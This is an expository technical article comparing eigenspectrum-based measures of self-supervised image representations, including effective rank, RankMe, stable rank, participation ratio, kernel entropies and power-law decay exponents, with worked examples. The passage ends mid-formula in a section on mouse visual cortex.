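# Judging self-supervised representations by their eigenspectrum: effective rank, spectral entropy, stable rank and power-law decay

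## Self-supervised features, their covariance and its eigenvalues

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The trained network turns each input, most often an image, into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other software can use in place of the raw pixels, for instance to name the object in a photograph. Because training uses no labels, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the vectors are any good. One way to assess them is to look only at how they scatter, by computing the covariance matrix of the features of many images and listing its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. This list is called the eigenspectrum. Effective rank, spectral entropy, stable rank and the exponent of a fitted power law each summarize it as a single number, which researchers use to choose among trained networks without labels.

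### Encoders, projectors and views

Most of the training methods follow a template called joint embedding. The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of the same image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours or blurring it. An encoder, which is a large network, maps each view to a representation. A projector, a small network on top of the encoder, maps the representation to an embedding. Training reduces a loss that is low when the embeddings of the two views agree. After training, users keep the encoder and discard the projector.

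Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, found a reason to discard the projector: when they trained a classifier on each, the representation did more than 10% better than the embedding. They conjectured that the loss makes the embedding insensitive to the alterations, so the projector drops information about colour or orientation that a later task may need. To check, they trained small networks to guess which of four rotations an image had undergone. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from the representation but only 25.6% of the time from the embedding, barely better than chance.

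The template has an obvious loophole. An encoder that gives every image the same vector makes all views agree perfectly and is useless. The methods that recur in the literature on eigenspectra differ largely in how they close it:

- SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a contrastive loss: each view's embedding must lie closer to its partner than to the embeddings of other images in the same batch.
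- VICReg, from Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) in the paper of that name, pulls the two embeddings together, keeps the standard deviation of every coordinate above a threshold, and pushes the covariances between coordinates towards zero.
- Barlow Twins, from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) in *Barlow Twins*, correlates every coordinate of one view's embedding with every coordinate of the other's and drives the resulting matrix towards the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
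- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Its successor DINOv2, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, adds a matching task on hidden patches of the image.
- I-JEPA, from Assran and colleagues (2023) in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, predicts the representations of several blocks of an image from one visible block, without hand-made alterations. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) credits the asymmetry between the predicting and the target network with a central part in preventing collapse.
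- Masked autoencoders, from He, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide about 75% of an image's patches and reconstruct the missing pixels. They have a decoder in place of a projector, and it too is thrown away.

### Why the loss does not settle the matter, and what probes cost

A low training loss is poor evidence of a good encoder. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their loss was the squared distance between the embeddings of the two views. Test accuracy rose with the final loss, from 35.44% at a loss of 0.00 to 70.85% at 7.01 and 84.41% at 39.04. The comparison is slightly unfair because the versions normalise their embeddings differently and so cannot all reach zero, but choosing the version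 with the lowest loss would still have meant choosing the least accurate one.

The same reversal occurs in SimCLR. Chen and colleagues varied the scaling inside the loss and recorded how often the network matched a view to its partner. A setting with 92.1% matching success gave 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while one with 87.8% gave 64.4%. ImageNet is a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Part of the reason for the reversal is that the loss measures performance on an artificial task, using embeddings that are not used after training. In DINO and I-JEPA the target also changes during training, so a falling loss may mean only that the target has become easier to match.

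Researchers therefore judge encoders with probes. For a linear probe, they freeze the encoder, compute the representations of a labelled training set, fit a linear classifier to them and report its accuracy on test images. A k-nearest-neighbour probe requires no training. It stores the labelled representations and labels each new image by a vote among the k closest. Caron and colleagues added the k-nearest-neighbour probe because linear accuracy varied widely with settings such as the learning rate, and they found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.

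Both probes favour features that a simple classifier can use as they stand, so neither is a neutral measure of quality. He et al. varied the share of patches that a masked autoencoder hides and saw linear-probe accuracy range from 54.6% to 73.5%. When they fine-tuned all the encoder's weights on labelled data, the share affected accuracy much less. A spectral measure that predicts probe accuracy therefore favours the same kind of features as the probe.

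Both probes also need labels, so self-supervised methods depend on labelled data more than their name suggests. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) point out in *RankMe* that researchers had tuned all the existing joint-embedding methods using accuracy on labelled data. Someone with a large archive of unlabelled scans has no comparable measure to tune by.

A label-free measure saves computing time as well. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, timed their spectral measure against a linear probe on a single A100 graphics processor. On ImageNet it took about 4 minutes against 58, on CIFAR-10 3 seconds against 48, and on STL10, another small image set, 5 seconds against 80. The probe needs many passes over the training features (100 on ImageNet), whereas the measure needs one eigenvalue computation on the features of the validation images. I would not make too much of the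 fifteenfold saving, to borrow the caution a practitioner might voice: 

training one Barlow Twins encoder took Zbontar and colleagues about 124 hours on 32 processors, next to which an hour of probing is small change. A nearest-neighbour probe, which needs only one pass over the data, would also narrow the gap. The time adds up when there are many networks and many tasks to test, but the labels are the bigger saving.

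### From a cloud of points to a list of eigenvalues

Suppose a network has processed N images and produced K numbers for each. Stacking the vectors as rows gives the feature matrix Z, with N rows and K columns. Subtracting each column's mean centres the cloud of points on the origin. The covariance matrix is then

C = (1/N) ZᵀZ,

a K-by-K table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, the covariance of each pair of coordinates. (Some authors divide by N − 1, which rescales every eigenvalue equally.) An eigenvector of C is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Cv = λv. For a v of length one, the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the cloud along v. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the cloud's longest axis, the next to the longest axis at right angles to it, and so on, and together they add up to the total variance.

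The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) form a long thin rectangle along the diagonal. Each coordinate has variance 2.5 and the covariance between them is 2, so the eigenvalues are 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it. The diagonal therefore carries 90% of the variance, which can't be seen from the coordinate variances alone because they are equal.

The same information sits in a second matrix, the Gram matrix

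G = ZZᵀ.

This one is N by N, and its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the features of images i and j, a measure of how similar they are. A kernel matrix generalises it by allowing other similarity functions in place of the dot product. To see that C and G share their non-zero eigenvalues up to scale, take an eigenvector v of C with λ above zero and apply G to the vector Zv:

G(Zv) = Z(ZᵀZ)v = Z(NCv) = Nλ(Zv).

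So Zv is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue Nλ. It is not the zero vector, because its squared length is Nλ times that of v. The same argument works from G back to C, and any extra eigenvalues of the larger matrix are zero. For the four points, G has eigenvalues 18, 2, 0 and 0, and dividing the first two by four gives back 4.5 and 0.5.

Singular values give a third route to the same list. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as Z = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and S holds the non-negative singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. Substituting this gives ZᵀZ = VS²Vᵀ and ZZᵀ = US²Uᵀ, so

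λₖ = σₖ²/N.

In the example the singular values are about 4.24 and 1.41. The ratio between the two directions is 3 to 1 in singular values and 9 to 1 in eigenvalues, so the same cloud looks more even in a paper that reports singular values. For computation, one uses the smaller matrix, which is the Gram matrix when there are 2,048 features and 500 images.

### Collapse and whitening

If all four points fall on the same spot, both eigenvalues are zero. This is complete collapse, the loophole described above. If the points instead spread along a line, one eigenvalue is positive and the other is zero. This is dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along far fewer directions than the space has. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes it as redundancy, with different coordinates carrying the same information.

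Hua and colleagues plotted both kinds of collapse by giving their CIFAR-10 network a projector with only two outputs. When they trained the network only for agreement between views of the same image, the embeddings shrank to a point, and a linear probe on the representation reached 28.56% accuracy. They then added a layer that fixes the variance of each coordinate at one. The embeddings spread out along a single line, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. When they also removed the correlation between the coordinates, the embeddings formed a two-dimensional cloud, and accuracy rose to 72.45%.

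The difference between a line and a cloud is modest with two outputs. With 128 outputs, it was the difference between 70.85% and 84.41% in the experiment on training losses. The network with fixed variances in that experiment had a standard deviation of 1.00 per coordinate, which looks healthy, but an average correlation of 0.99 between coordinates, so checking coordinates one at a time would have missed the problem. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) calls dimensional collapse hard to detect and treats rapidly decaying singular values as a sign of it.

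A contrastive loss pushes different images apart, but this does not fully prevent dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, computed the spectrum of SimCLR's 128-dimensional embeddings and found that some of the values drop to zero. They also found that the projector prevents the same collapse in the representation beneath it, which is one reason the spectra of the embedding and the representation can look quite different.

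Whitening is the opposite extreme. It rotates the cloud onto its own axes, divides by the standard deviation along each, and (in the variant that Hua and colleagues use) rotates back. In symbols, if C = VΛVᵀ with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, the whitened features are

Y = ZVΛ^(−1/2)Vᵀ,

and their covariance matrix is the identity. The thin rectangle of four points becomes a square, with both eigenvalues equal to 1. The recipe works only if no eigenvalue is zero, since there is no way to stretch a direction in which nothing varies. Zbontar and colleagues describe part of the Barlow Twins loss as a soft form of whitening, because it penalises correlations without forcing them to vanish.

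### What "feature richness" means

The feature richness of an eigenspectrum means how evenly the variance spreads over directions. Features spread along a line are less rich in this sense than features spread over a square. The spectrum doesn't show whether the variation has anything to do with the content of the images.

In a thought experiment, Agrawal and colleagues shuffle a good set of features so that each image receives the vector of another image. This leaves the set of vectors, and therefore every eigenvalue, unchanged, but removes the link between features and labels. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *LiDAR* that even a random mapping can spread its outputs over many directions, producing a rich spectrum without useful content.

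An ablation by Zbontar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. ImageNet accuracy was 71.4% with their full loss, 57.3% with only the term that makes the views agree, and 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, with only the term that removes correlations. The decorrelation term acts on correlations between the two views and does not guarantee a flat spectrum, so the result is suggestive rather than a clean test. It does show that decorrelation is of little use unless something also ties the features to the image.

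How closely richness and usefulness are related in practice is therefore an empirical question. Studies usually answer it by ranking a set of trained networks twice, by the spectral measure and by probe accuracy, and comparing the rankings. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on four pairs in five.

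## Entropy and rank measures of a covariance or kernel matrix

The rank of the covariance matrix, the number of its eigenvalues above zero, is the simplest count of the directions in use. For features from a real network it is almost useless, because it nearly always equals the number of coordinates. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed because an arbitrarily small change in a matrix can alter it. For example, four points on a line through the origin have a covariance matrix of rank 1. If the computer rounds one coordinate in its seventh digit, the points no longer lie exactly on a line and the rank becomes 2.

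The usual fix is to set a threshold. One common rule, which Garrido and colleagues quote, treats a singular value as zero unless it exceeds the product of the largest singular value, the longer dimension of the matrix and a constant of about 10⁻⁷ (for 32-bit numbers). For the features of 25,600 images, the number Garrido and colleagues use for their own measure, the threshold is 0.26% of the largest singular value. The rank then counts a direction just above the threshold as much as the one with the largest singular value, and ignores a direction just below it.

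Researchers therefore prefer measures that weight each direction by its share of the total variance. In a tutorial on effective dimensionality, Del Giudice (2020) explains the result as an equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. A value of 3.7 means that the features' variance is about as spread out as if it were divided equally among 3.7 directions.

Suppose that five-dimensional features have covariance eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The total variance is 16, so the directions' shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The rank is 5, but common measures of the effective number of directions range from 2.00 to 4.59.

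### Effective rank and RankMe

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, had a signal-processing problem in mind: adjust a parameter until a matrix loses rank. The rank jumps between whole numbers, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. As a smooth substitute they divided the singular values by their sum and took the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the result:

erank(A) = exp(−Σ sₖ ln sₖ), with sₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

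The entropy of k equal shares is ln k, so its exponential is k. The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Rescaling or rotating the matrix does not change it. Roy and Vetterli's example is a 4-by-4 correlation matrix with a parameter ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the matrix still has rank 4, but its effective rank is only 1.49. In their practical test, the rank of a 3-by-3 matrix dropped by one at the correct parameter value, about 1.04. The effective rank had a sharper minimum there than the smallest singular value did. After they added noise, the effective rank still helped identify the correct value, while the smallest singular value was almost no help.

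RankMe, from Garrido and colleagues, applies this formula to a network's embedding matrix Z, with a tiny constant added to each share to keep the logarithm finite. They chose it over the thresholded rank because it needs no cut-off and also reflects how close the embeddings are to being whitened.

The formula can be applied to any matrix, though, and this has caused some confusion. It uses the singular values when applied to Z, but when applied to the covariance matrix C it uses the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of those singular values. In the example, the eigenvalue shares have an entropy of 1.875 bits, so the formula gives 2 to the power 1.875, or 3.67. The singular values are proportional to 2.83, 2, 1.41, 1 and 1, with shares of about 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.12, for which the formula gives 4.59.

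The singular-value version is never smaller than the eigenvalue version. Both use shares proportional to λ^s, with s = 1/2 for singular values and s = 1 for eigenvalues. The derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s times the variance of ln λ under those shares. This is never positive, so the entropy cannot increase as s rises from 1/2 to 1.

Roy and Vetterli used both versions. They defined the measure for a general matrix, but illustrated it with the covariance matrix of two highly correlated variables, where the effective rank is barely above 1. They also interpreted it in terms of compression, adapting a 1960 result by Campbell. They considered R independent random vectors with M coordinates each, whose variances along their principal axes are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and all products of one coordinate from each vector. Describing these products exactly takes Mᴿ coefficients. As R grows,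 roughly erankᴿ coefficients are enough for the relative error to vanish, so on average each vector has erank significant dimensions. For a cloud of features, the variances along the principal axes are the eigenvalues of C, so this interpretation supports 3.67 rather than RankMe's 4.59.

### Two quantities under one name

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites Garrido and colleagues for RankMe but defines it with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the example, this definition would give 3.67 and Garrido's would give 4.59, so values from the two papers are not comparable. Converting one into the other requires the whole spectrum.

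The choice between eigenvalues and singular values can even reverse a ranking. A second network whose features have only four nonzero eigenvalues, all equal, scores exactly 4 under both versions. That is above the example's score of 3.67 from eigenvalues but below its score of 4.59 from singular values.

Published formulas can also cause confusion. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, print RankMe without the exponential, which would give 1.52 here. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, state as a theorem that the effective rank from singular values is at most the exponential of the entropy from eigenvalues. The example contradicts this, since 4.59 is more than 3.67. Their proof scales both lists to sum to 1 and then treats the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values, which is possible only if exactly one singular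 value is nonzero.

### Participation ratio, stable rank and the condition number

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 16² / (64 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 256/86, or 2.98. We can compute it without finding the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of C, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of C. The rectangle of four points in the previous section had variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 2, so its participation ratio is 5² / (2.5² + 2² + 2² + 2.5²) = 1.22.

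The stable rank, r, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Rudelson and Vershynin (2007) called it the numerical rank in *Sampling from Large Matrices* and used it to work out how many rows of a matrix are needed to approximate it. They sampled rows at random, with probabilities proportional to squared length. For a fixed accuracy, on the order of r log r rows are enough, however large the matrix is. If a feature matrix has a low stable rank, a modest sample of images will therefore reveal its main axes. Tsitsulin and colleagues argue from this that well-spread features should be hard to estimate from a sample, and so should have a high stable rank.

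The stable rank never exceeds the rank, and small disturbances of the matrix barely change it. Ipsen and Saibaba illustrate the difference from ordinary rank with an n-by-n matrix whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its rank is n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. (RankMe approaches 4 for the same matrix as n grows.)

Unlike the rank, the stable rank of a matrix can rise when a column is deleted, as Ipsen and Saibaba show. For example, a representation might have 100 uncorrelated coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and another with a standard deviation of 10. The stable rank of all 101 is 2, but removing the high-variance coordinate raises it to 100. A single badly scaled coordinate can therefore make a representation look collapsed when it is not. For the same 101 coordinates, the participation ratio is about 4, the effective rank computed from eigenvalues is 20,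 and RankMe is 89.

NESum, which He and Ozay introduced in 2022 to measure how close features are to whitened, is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, point out that it is the stable rank under another name, provided the features are centred. The proof takes one line. For centred features σₖ² = Nλₖ, so

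stable rank(Z) = Σσₖ² / σ₁² = NΣλₖ / (Nλ₁) = Σλₖ / λ₁ = NESum.

In the example, both equal 16/8 = 2.00. Without centring, they can differ greatly because the largest singular value may mostly reflect the average feature vector.

The stable rank also depends on which matrix is used. Applying its formula to C instead of Z squares the eigenvalues and gives 86/64, or 1.34. Ipsen and Saibaba call the ratio Σλₖ/λ₁ of a covariance matrix the "intrinsic dimension", but in work on neural networks that name usually means the number of coordinates needed to describe a curved surface on which the features lie. Tsitsulin and colleagues print the stable-rank formula with one square missing, so rescaling the features changes its value.

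The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Tsitsulin and colleagues exclude zero singular values so that it stays finite when the features don't span their whole space. It comes from numerical analysis, where it bounds how much small errors in the data can grow in the solution of a linear system. In the example it is 2.83, or 8 if computed from eigenvalues. Low values mean an even spectrum. The condition number doesn't count directions, and it ignores all singular values between the largest and the smallest.

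### One family with a fixed order

Apart from the condition number, these measures are closely related. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy to a family with an adjustable order. With the order written as q and the eigenvalue shares as pᵢ, the Rényi entropy is

H_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q),

and its exponential, a number of directions, is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 0 turns every non-zero share into 1, so D₀ is the rank. At q = 2 the formula becomes 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. As q → ∞, the largest share dominates the sum and D_q tends to 1/p₁, the stable rank. At q = 1 the formula for H_q gives 0/0, but differentiating the numerator and denominator yields the limit −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, the Shannon entropy, so D₁ is the effective rank computed from eigenvalues.

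The order of the values is also fixed. Rewriting the sum as Σ pᵢ · pᵢ^(q−1) gives

1/D_q = (Σ pᵢ · pᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(q−1)).

The right-hand side is a power mean of the shares, in which each share also serves as its own weight. Picture choosing a unit of variance at random and noting the share of the direction it belongs to. D_q is the reciprocal of the average share found in this way, and q determines the kind of average. At q = 0 it is the harmonic mean, which is 0.2 in the example. At q = 1 it is the geometric mean (0.27), at q = 2 the ordinary arithmetic mean (0.34) and at q = ∞ the maximum (0.5). A power mean cannot fall when its exponent rises, so D_q cannot rise with q. For every spectrum, then,

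stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank from eigenvalues ≤ rank.

All four are equal if the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. RankMe computed from singular values takes the Shannon entropy of a different set of shares, so it isn't a member of this family, but it always falls between the effective rank computed from eigenvalues and the rank.

### Which part of the spectrum moves each measure

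Raising the order gives more weight to large eigenvalues relative to small ones. An appendix by Skean and colleagues incorrectly states the reverse. The table shows how differently the measures respond when one end of the example spectrum changes. In the fourth column, the largest eigenvalue doubles from 8 to 16. The fifth column adds 100 directions to the original features, each with a variance of 0.01, which together hold about 6% of the new total variance.

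| Measure | Order q | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | Largest doubled | 100 faint directions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| RankMe (singular values) | none | 4.59 | 4.28 | 49.5 |
| Effective rank (eigenvalues) | 1 | 3.67 | 2.83 | 5.57 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2.98 | 2.07 | 3.36 |
| Stable rank, NESum | ∞ | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| Condition number | none | 2.83 | 4.00 | 28.3 |

Doubling the main axis lowers the stable rank by a quarter and RankMe by only 7%. The faint directions hardly affect the stable rank but multiply RankMe by more than ten, because RankMe uses singular values rather than variances. A direction with 1/800 of the largest variance has about 1/28 of the largest singular value, and a hundred such directions add up. This sensitivity is useful if the faint directions carry fine distinctions between images, which the stable rank doesn't reflect, but it inflates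 RankMe if they are noise.

The stable rank also does not depend on how the total of the eigenvalues after the largest is divided among them. It is 2.00 for two eigenvalues of 8, and also for one eigenvalue of 8 followed by eight hundred of 0.01.

The measures emphasise different parts of the spectrum, so which of two networks has the richer features can depend on the measure. A cloud with three equal eigenvalues scores 3 on every measure. Compared with the example, it is richer by stable rank (3 against 2.00) and slightly richer by participation ratio (3 against 2.98), but poorer by effective rank and RankMe.

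Near a flat spectrum, the stable rank is more sensitive than the effective rank. Arputharaj and colleagues generated artificial spectra of 100 to 5,000 eigenvalues with varying steepness. Around the flat spectrum, NESum (the stable rank) changed quickly and RankMe (the effective rank) changed slowly. The condition number was largely uninformative until the spectrum became steep. Entropy has its maximum at the flat spectrum, so small departures barely lower it, whereas the stable rank drops as soon as one eigenvalue exceeds the others. If one of 100 equal eigenvalues rises by 10%, the stable rank falls from 100 to 91 and the effective rank to 99.995.

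Effective rank and stable rank can differ widely in practice, as results from a small text encoder show. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained one encoder to predict hidden words and another to predict both hidden words and the internal features of hidden passages. On sentences from a sentiment test, the encoder trained on both tasks had an effective rank of 384, 5% higher than the other's 364, and a stable rank of 6.98, 70% higher than the other's 4.11.

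Different rank measures can give values as far apart as 384 and 7 for the same smoothly falling spectrum, so such a gap need not be an error. For example, if there are 512 eigenvalues, the width given for Boukhari's model, and the i-th is 1/i, the stable rank is 6.8, the participation ratio 28, the effective rank from eigenvalues 117 and RankMe 410. Someone who reads these as the number of directions in use could conclude either that the features have collapsed or that they fill most of their space, depending on the measure.

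The same calculation helps explain an inconsistency in Boukhari's results. For the encoder with both tasks, the paper reports an effective rank of 384 and a spectral entropy of 0.765, divided by the logarithm of the feature dimension so that it runs from 0 to 1. With 512 dimensions, that entropy corresponds to an effective rank of only about 118. The most likely explanation is that the entropy was computed from eigenvalues and the effective rank from singular values, although the paper defines both with singular values.

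Tsitsulin and colleagues divide RankMe by the feature dimension d to compare networks of different widths, which gives 0.92 for the example. Dividing by d makes values comparable only if the spectrum stays equally even as it gets longer. With eigenvalues of 1/i, the stable rank divided by d is 0.052 for 100 dimensions and 0.0075 for 1,000, although both spectra follow the same rule. Arputharaj and colleagues found this kind of decline with width for both RankMe and NESum whenever the artificial spectrum decayed from the largest eigenvalue onward.

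### From covariance matrices to kernel matrices

The entropy formulas need only a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so they also work for the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix, whose entries are similarities between pairs of images. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) developed this idea in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* to avoid estimating the probability distribution behind a data set. Ordinary entropy depends on that distribution, which is difficult to estimate in many dimensions.

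They started from a known shortcut for order 2. If one estimates the distribution by placing a small Gaussian bump on every data point, the Rényi entropy of order 2 reduces, apart from a constant, to

−ln(Σ Kᵢⱼ² / n²),

where K is the n-by-n matrix of Gaussian similarities. The distribution itself has dropped out, and only pairwise similarities remain. The sum of the squared entries of K is also the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues therefore replaced the exponent 2 by a general order and defined the matrix-based Rényi entropy as

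S_q(K) = ln(Σ (λᵢ(K) / tr K)^q) / (1 − q),

where tr K, the sum of the diagonal entries, scales the eigenvalues to sum to 1. They showed that it satisfies axioms close to Rényi's own. The infinitely divisible kernels of their title stay valid kernels when one raises every entry to any positive power, and this property lets the definition extend to joint entropy and mutual information.

As q approaches 1, S_q becomes the von Neumann entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of a matrix's scaled eigenvalues. With the dot product as the similarity, K is the Gram matrix ZZᵀ. For centred features, K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as C up to a common factor, which dividing by the trace removes. The exponential of the von Neumann entropy is then the effective rank computed from eigenvalues, 3.67 in the example. Skean and colleagues use this version for language models and note that the covariance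 matrix gives the same answer with less computation when there are more samples than features.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022 to measure the diversity of a collection, is the exponential of the von Neumann entropy of K/n, where K is the similarity matrix of n items and each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. With a non-linear similarity, the score counts distinct items rather than directions. If all the items are identical, every entry of K is 1, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the score is 1. If no two items are similar, K is the identity and the score is n. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 give K/n eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75. The score is at most the number of items, whereas effective rank is also limited by the number of feature dimensions.

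### Diffusion spectral entropy and its kernel width

Diffusion spectral entropy, which Liao and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds its kernel matrix from distances between features. In the version that Arputharaj and colleagues use, the similarity of images i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = c · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2w²),

with w for the width of the kernel and c for a constant. One then divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row sum and its column sum. The resulting matrix K has the same eigenvalues as a random walk that hops from image to image and prefers near neighbours, hence "diffusion". The measure is the Shannon entropy of the scaled eigenvalues. An optional exponent represents the number of steps of the walk, and Arputharaj and colleagues set it to 1.

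The entropy depends heavily on the kernel width w. If w is very small, each image is similar only to itself, so K is close to the identity and the entropy is close to ln N, whatever the shape of the cloud. If w is very large, all images are almost equally similar to each other, so one eigenvalue accounts for nearly all of the trace and the entropy is close to zero, again whatever the shape. For two images at distance 1, the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue of K to the larger is practically 1 for a width of 0.1, 0.245 for a width of 1 and 0.0025 for a width of 10.

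Self-Cluster, from Tsitsulin and colleagues, looks unrelated at first. It measures how far features bunch together compared with random points on a sphere. Scale every feature vector to length 1, write X for the matrix of scaled vectors, and let Q be the sum of the squared dot products over all pairs of images, including each image with itself. The N self-pairs contribute 1 each. For random directions in d dimensions the squared dot product of two different vectors averages 1/d, so the expected total is E = N + N(N−1)/d. If all vectors coincide, Q reaches its maximum of N². The measure places Q on the scale between these values:

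Self-Cluster = (Q − E) / (N² − E).

Self-Cluster is about 0 for evenly scattered features and 1 for complete collapse. (Both Tsitsulin's and Arputharaj's papers print the norm of XXᵀ in place of its square Q, but the mean and maximum they give are for the square.) Tsitsulin and colleagues skipped Self-Cluster on the ImageNet training set because XXᵀ has an entry for every pair of images. Arputharaj and colleagues avoid computing XXᵀ by using the d-by-d matrix XᵀX, which has the same sum of squared entries and can be added up batch by batch.

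Self-Cluster turns out to be a participation ratio in disguise. Q is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and the eigenvalues themselves add up to N because every vector has length 1. Their participation ratio is thus PR = N²/Q. When there are many more images than dimensions,

Self-Cluster ≈ (d/PR − 1) / (d − 1).

If the five eigenvalues of the example came from unit-length features in this way, Self-Cluster would be 0.17.

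### Why the two measures mirror each other

Over 260 vision models and six data sets, Arputharaj and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.999 and −0.998 for diffusion spectral entropy and Self-Cluster. Their explanation begins with the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, which is 2 − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. Substituting this into the kernel gives

Gᵢⱼ = c′ · exp(xᵢ·xⱼ / w²),

with a new constant c′. They use a width of 10. The exponent then lies between −0.01 and 0.01, where the exponential is almost a straight line, so

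Gᵢⱼ ≈ c′ · (1 + xᵢ·xⱼ / w²).

Apart from constants and row sums, the kernel matrix therefore contains only the dot products in XXᵀ, the same matrix that determines Self-Cluster. When features bunch together, a few eigenvalues of XXᵀ dominate, which raises the sum of squares and lowers the entropy.

The entropy is computed from the eigenvalues of K, one of which is exactly 1 because of the division by row sums. To the same approximation, subtracting that component leaves the dot products of the centred vectors divided by Nw². The remaining eigenvalues of K are therefore λₖ/w², where the λₖ are the covariance eigenvalues of the unit-length features. The λₖ add up to 1 − ‖m‖², where m is the average feature vector, so with w = 10 the remaining eigenvalues of K make up at most 1% of the total weight.

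At that width, both measures depend mainly on the length of the average vector, m. Suppose the unit-length features scatter evenly around m in 1,000 dimensions. When the squared length ‖m‖² is 0, 0.5 and 0.9, Self-Cluster is about 0, 0.25 and 0.81, respectively, and diffusion spectral entropy is about 0.124, 0.066 and 0.015. For 10,000 images, the subsample size that Arputharaj and colleagues use, the entropy can be as high as ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

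The near-perfect correspondence between the two measures therefore depends on the kernel width. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a width of 10 is much larger than any distance between them, and the entropy varies over barely 1% of its range. The small size of these differences doesn't affect a rank correlation as long as their order is stable. When the width is well below typical distances, the exponential is no longer close to a straight line, near neighbours dominate the kernel, and the algebra gives no reason to expect such close agreement.

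## Fitting a power law to the eigenvalues

Rank and entropy measures accept eigenvalues that fall off in any pattern. α-ReQ, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, instead assumes that they follow a power law,

λᵢ = c · i^(−α),

and summarises them by the decay exponent α. If α is 0, all the eigenvalues are equal. If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. The idea came from neuroscience, where an exponent near 1 had turned up in the visual cortex of mice.

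### The exponent in mouse visual cortex

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, while mice looked at some 2,800 natural images. They treated neurons as features, so each row of the feature matrix corresponded to an image and each column to a neuron.

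A neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same image, and this noise adds variance. Stringer and colleagues therefore showed every image twice. They found the principal axes from one set of responses and measured how the two sets varied together along each axis. The noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it averages out and leaves the variance that depends on the image. On a log-log plot, a line fitted to eigenvalues 11 to 500 had a slope close to −1.

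Stringer and colleagues also proved that a smooth code cannot have too flat a spectrum. Smooth here means differentiable, so that a tiny change in the image causes only a tiny change in the activity. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use a simple model that shows where the limit comes from. In the model, neurons encode a single angle θ, such as the tilt of a line, and they come in pairs with the responses

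n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

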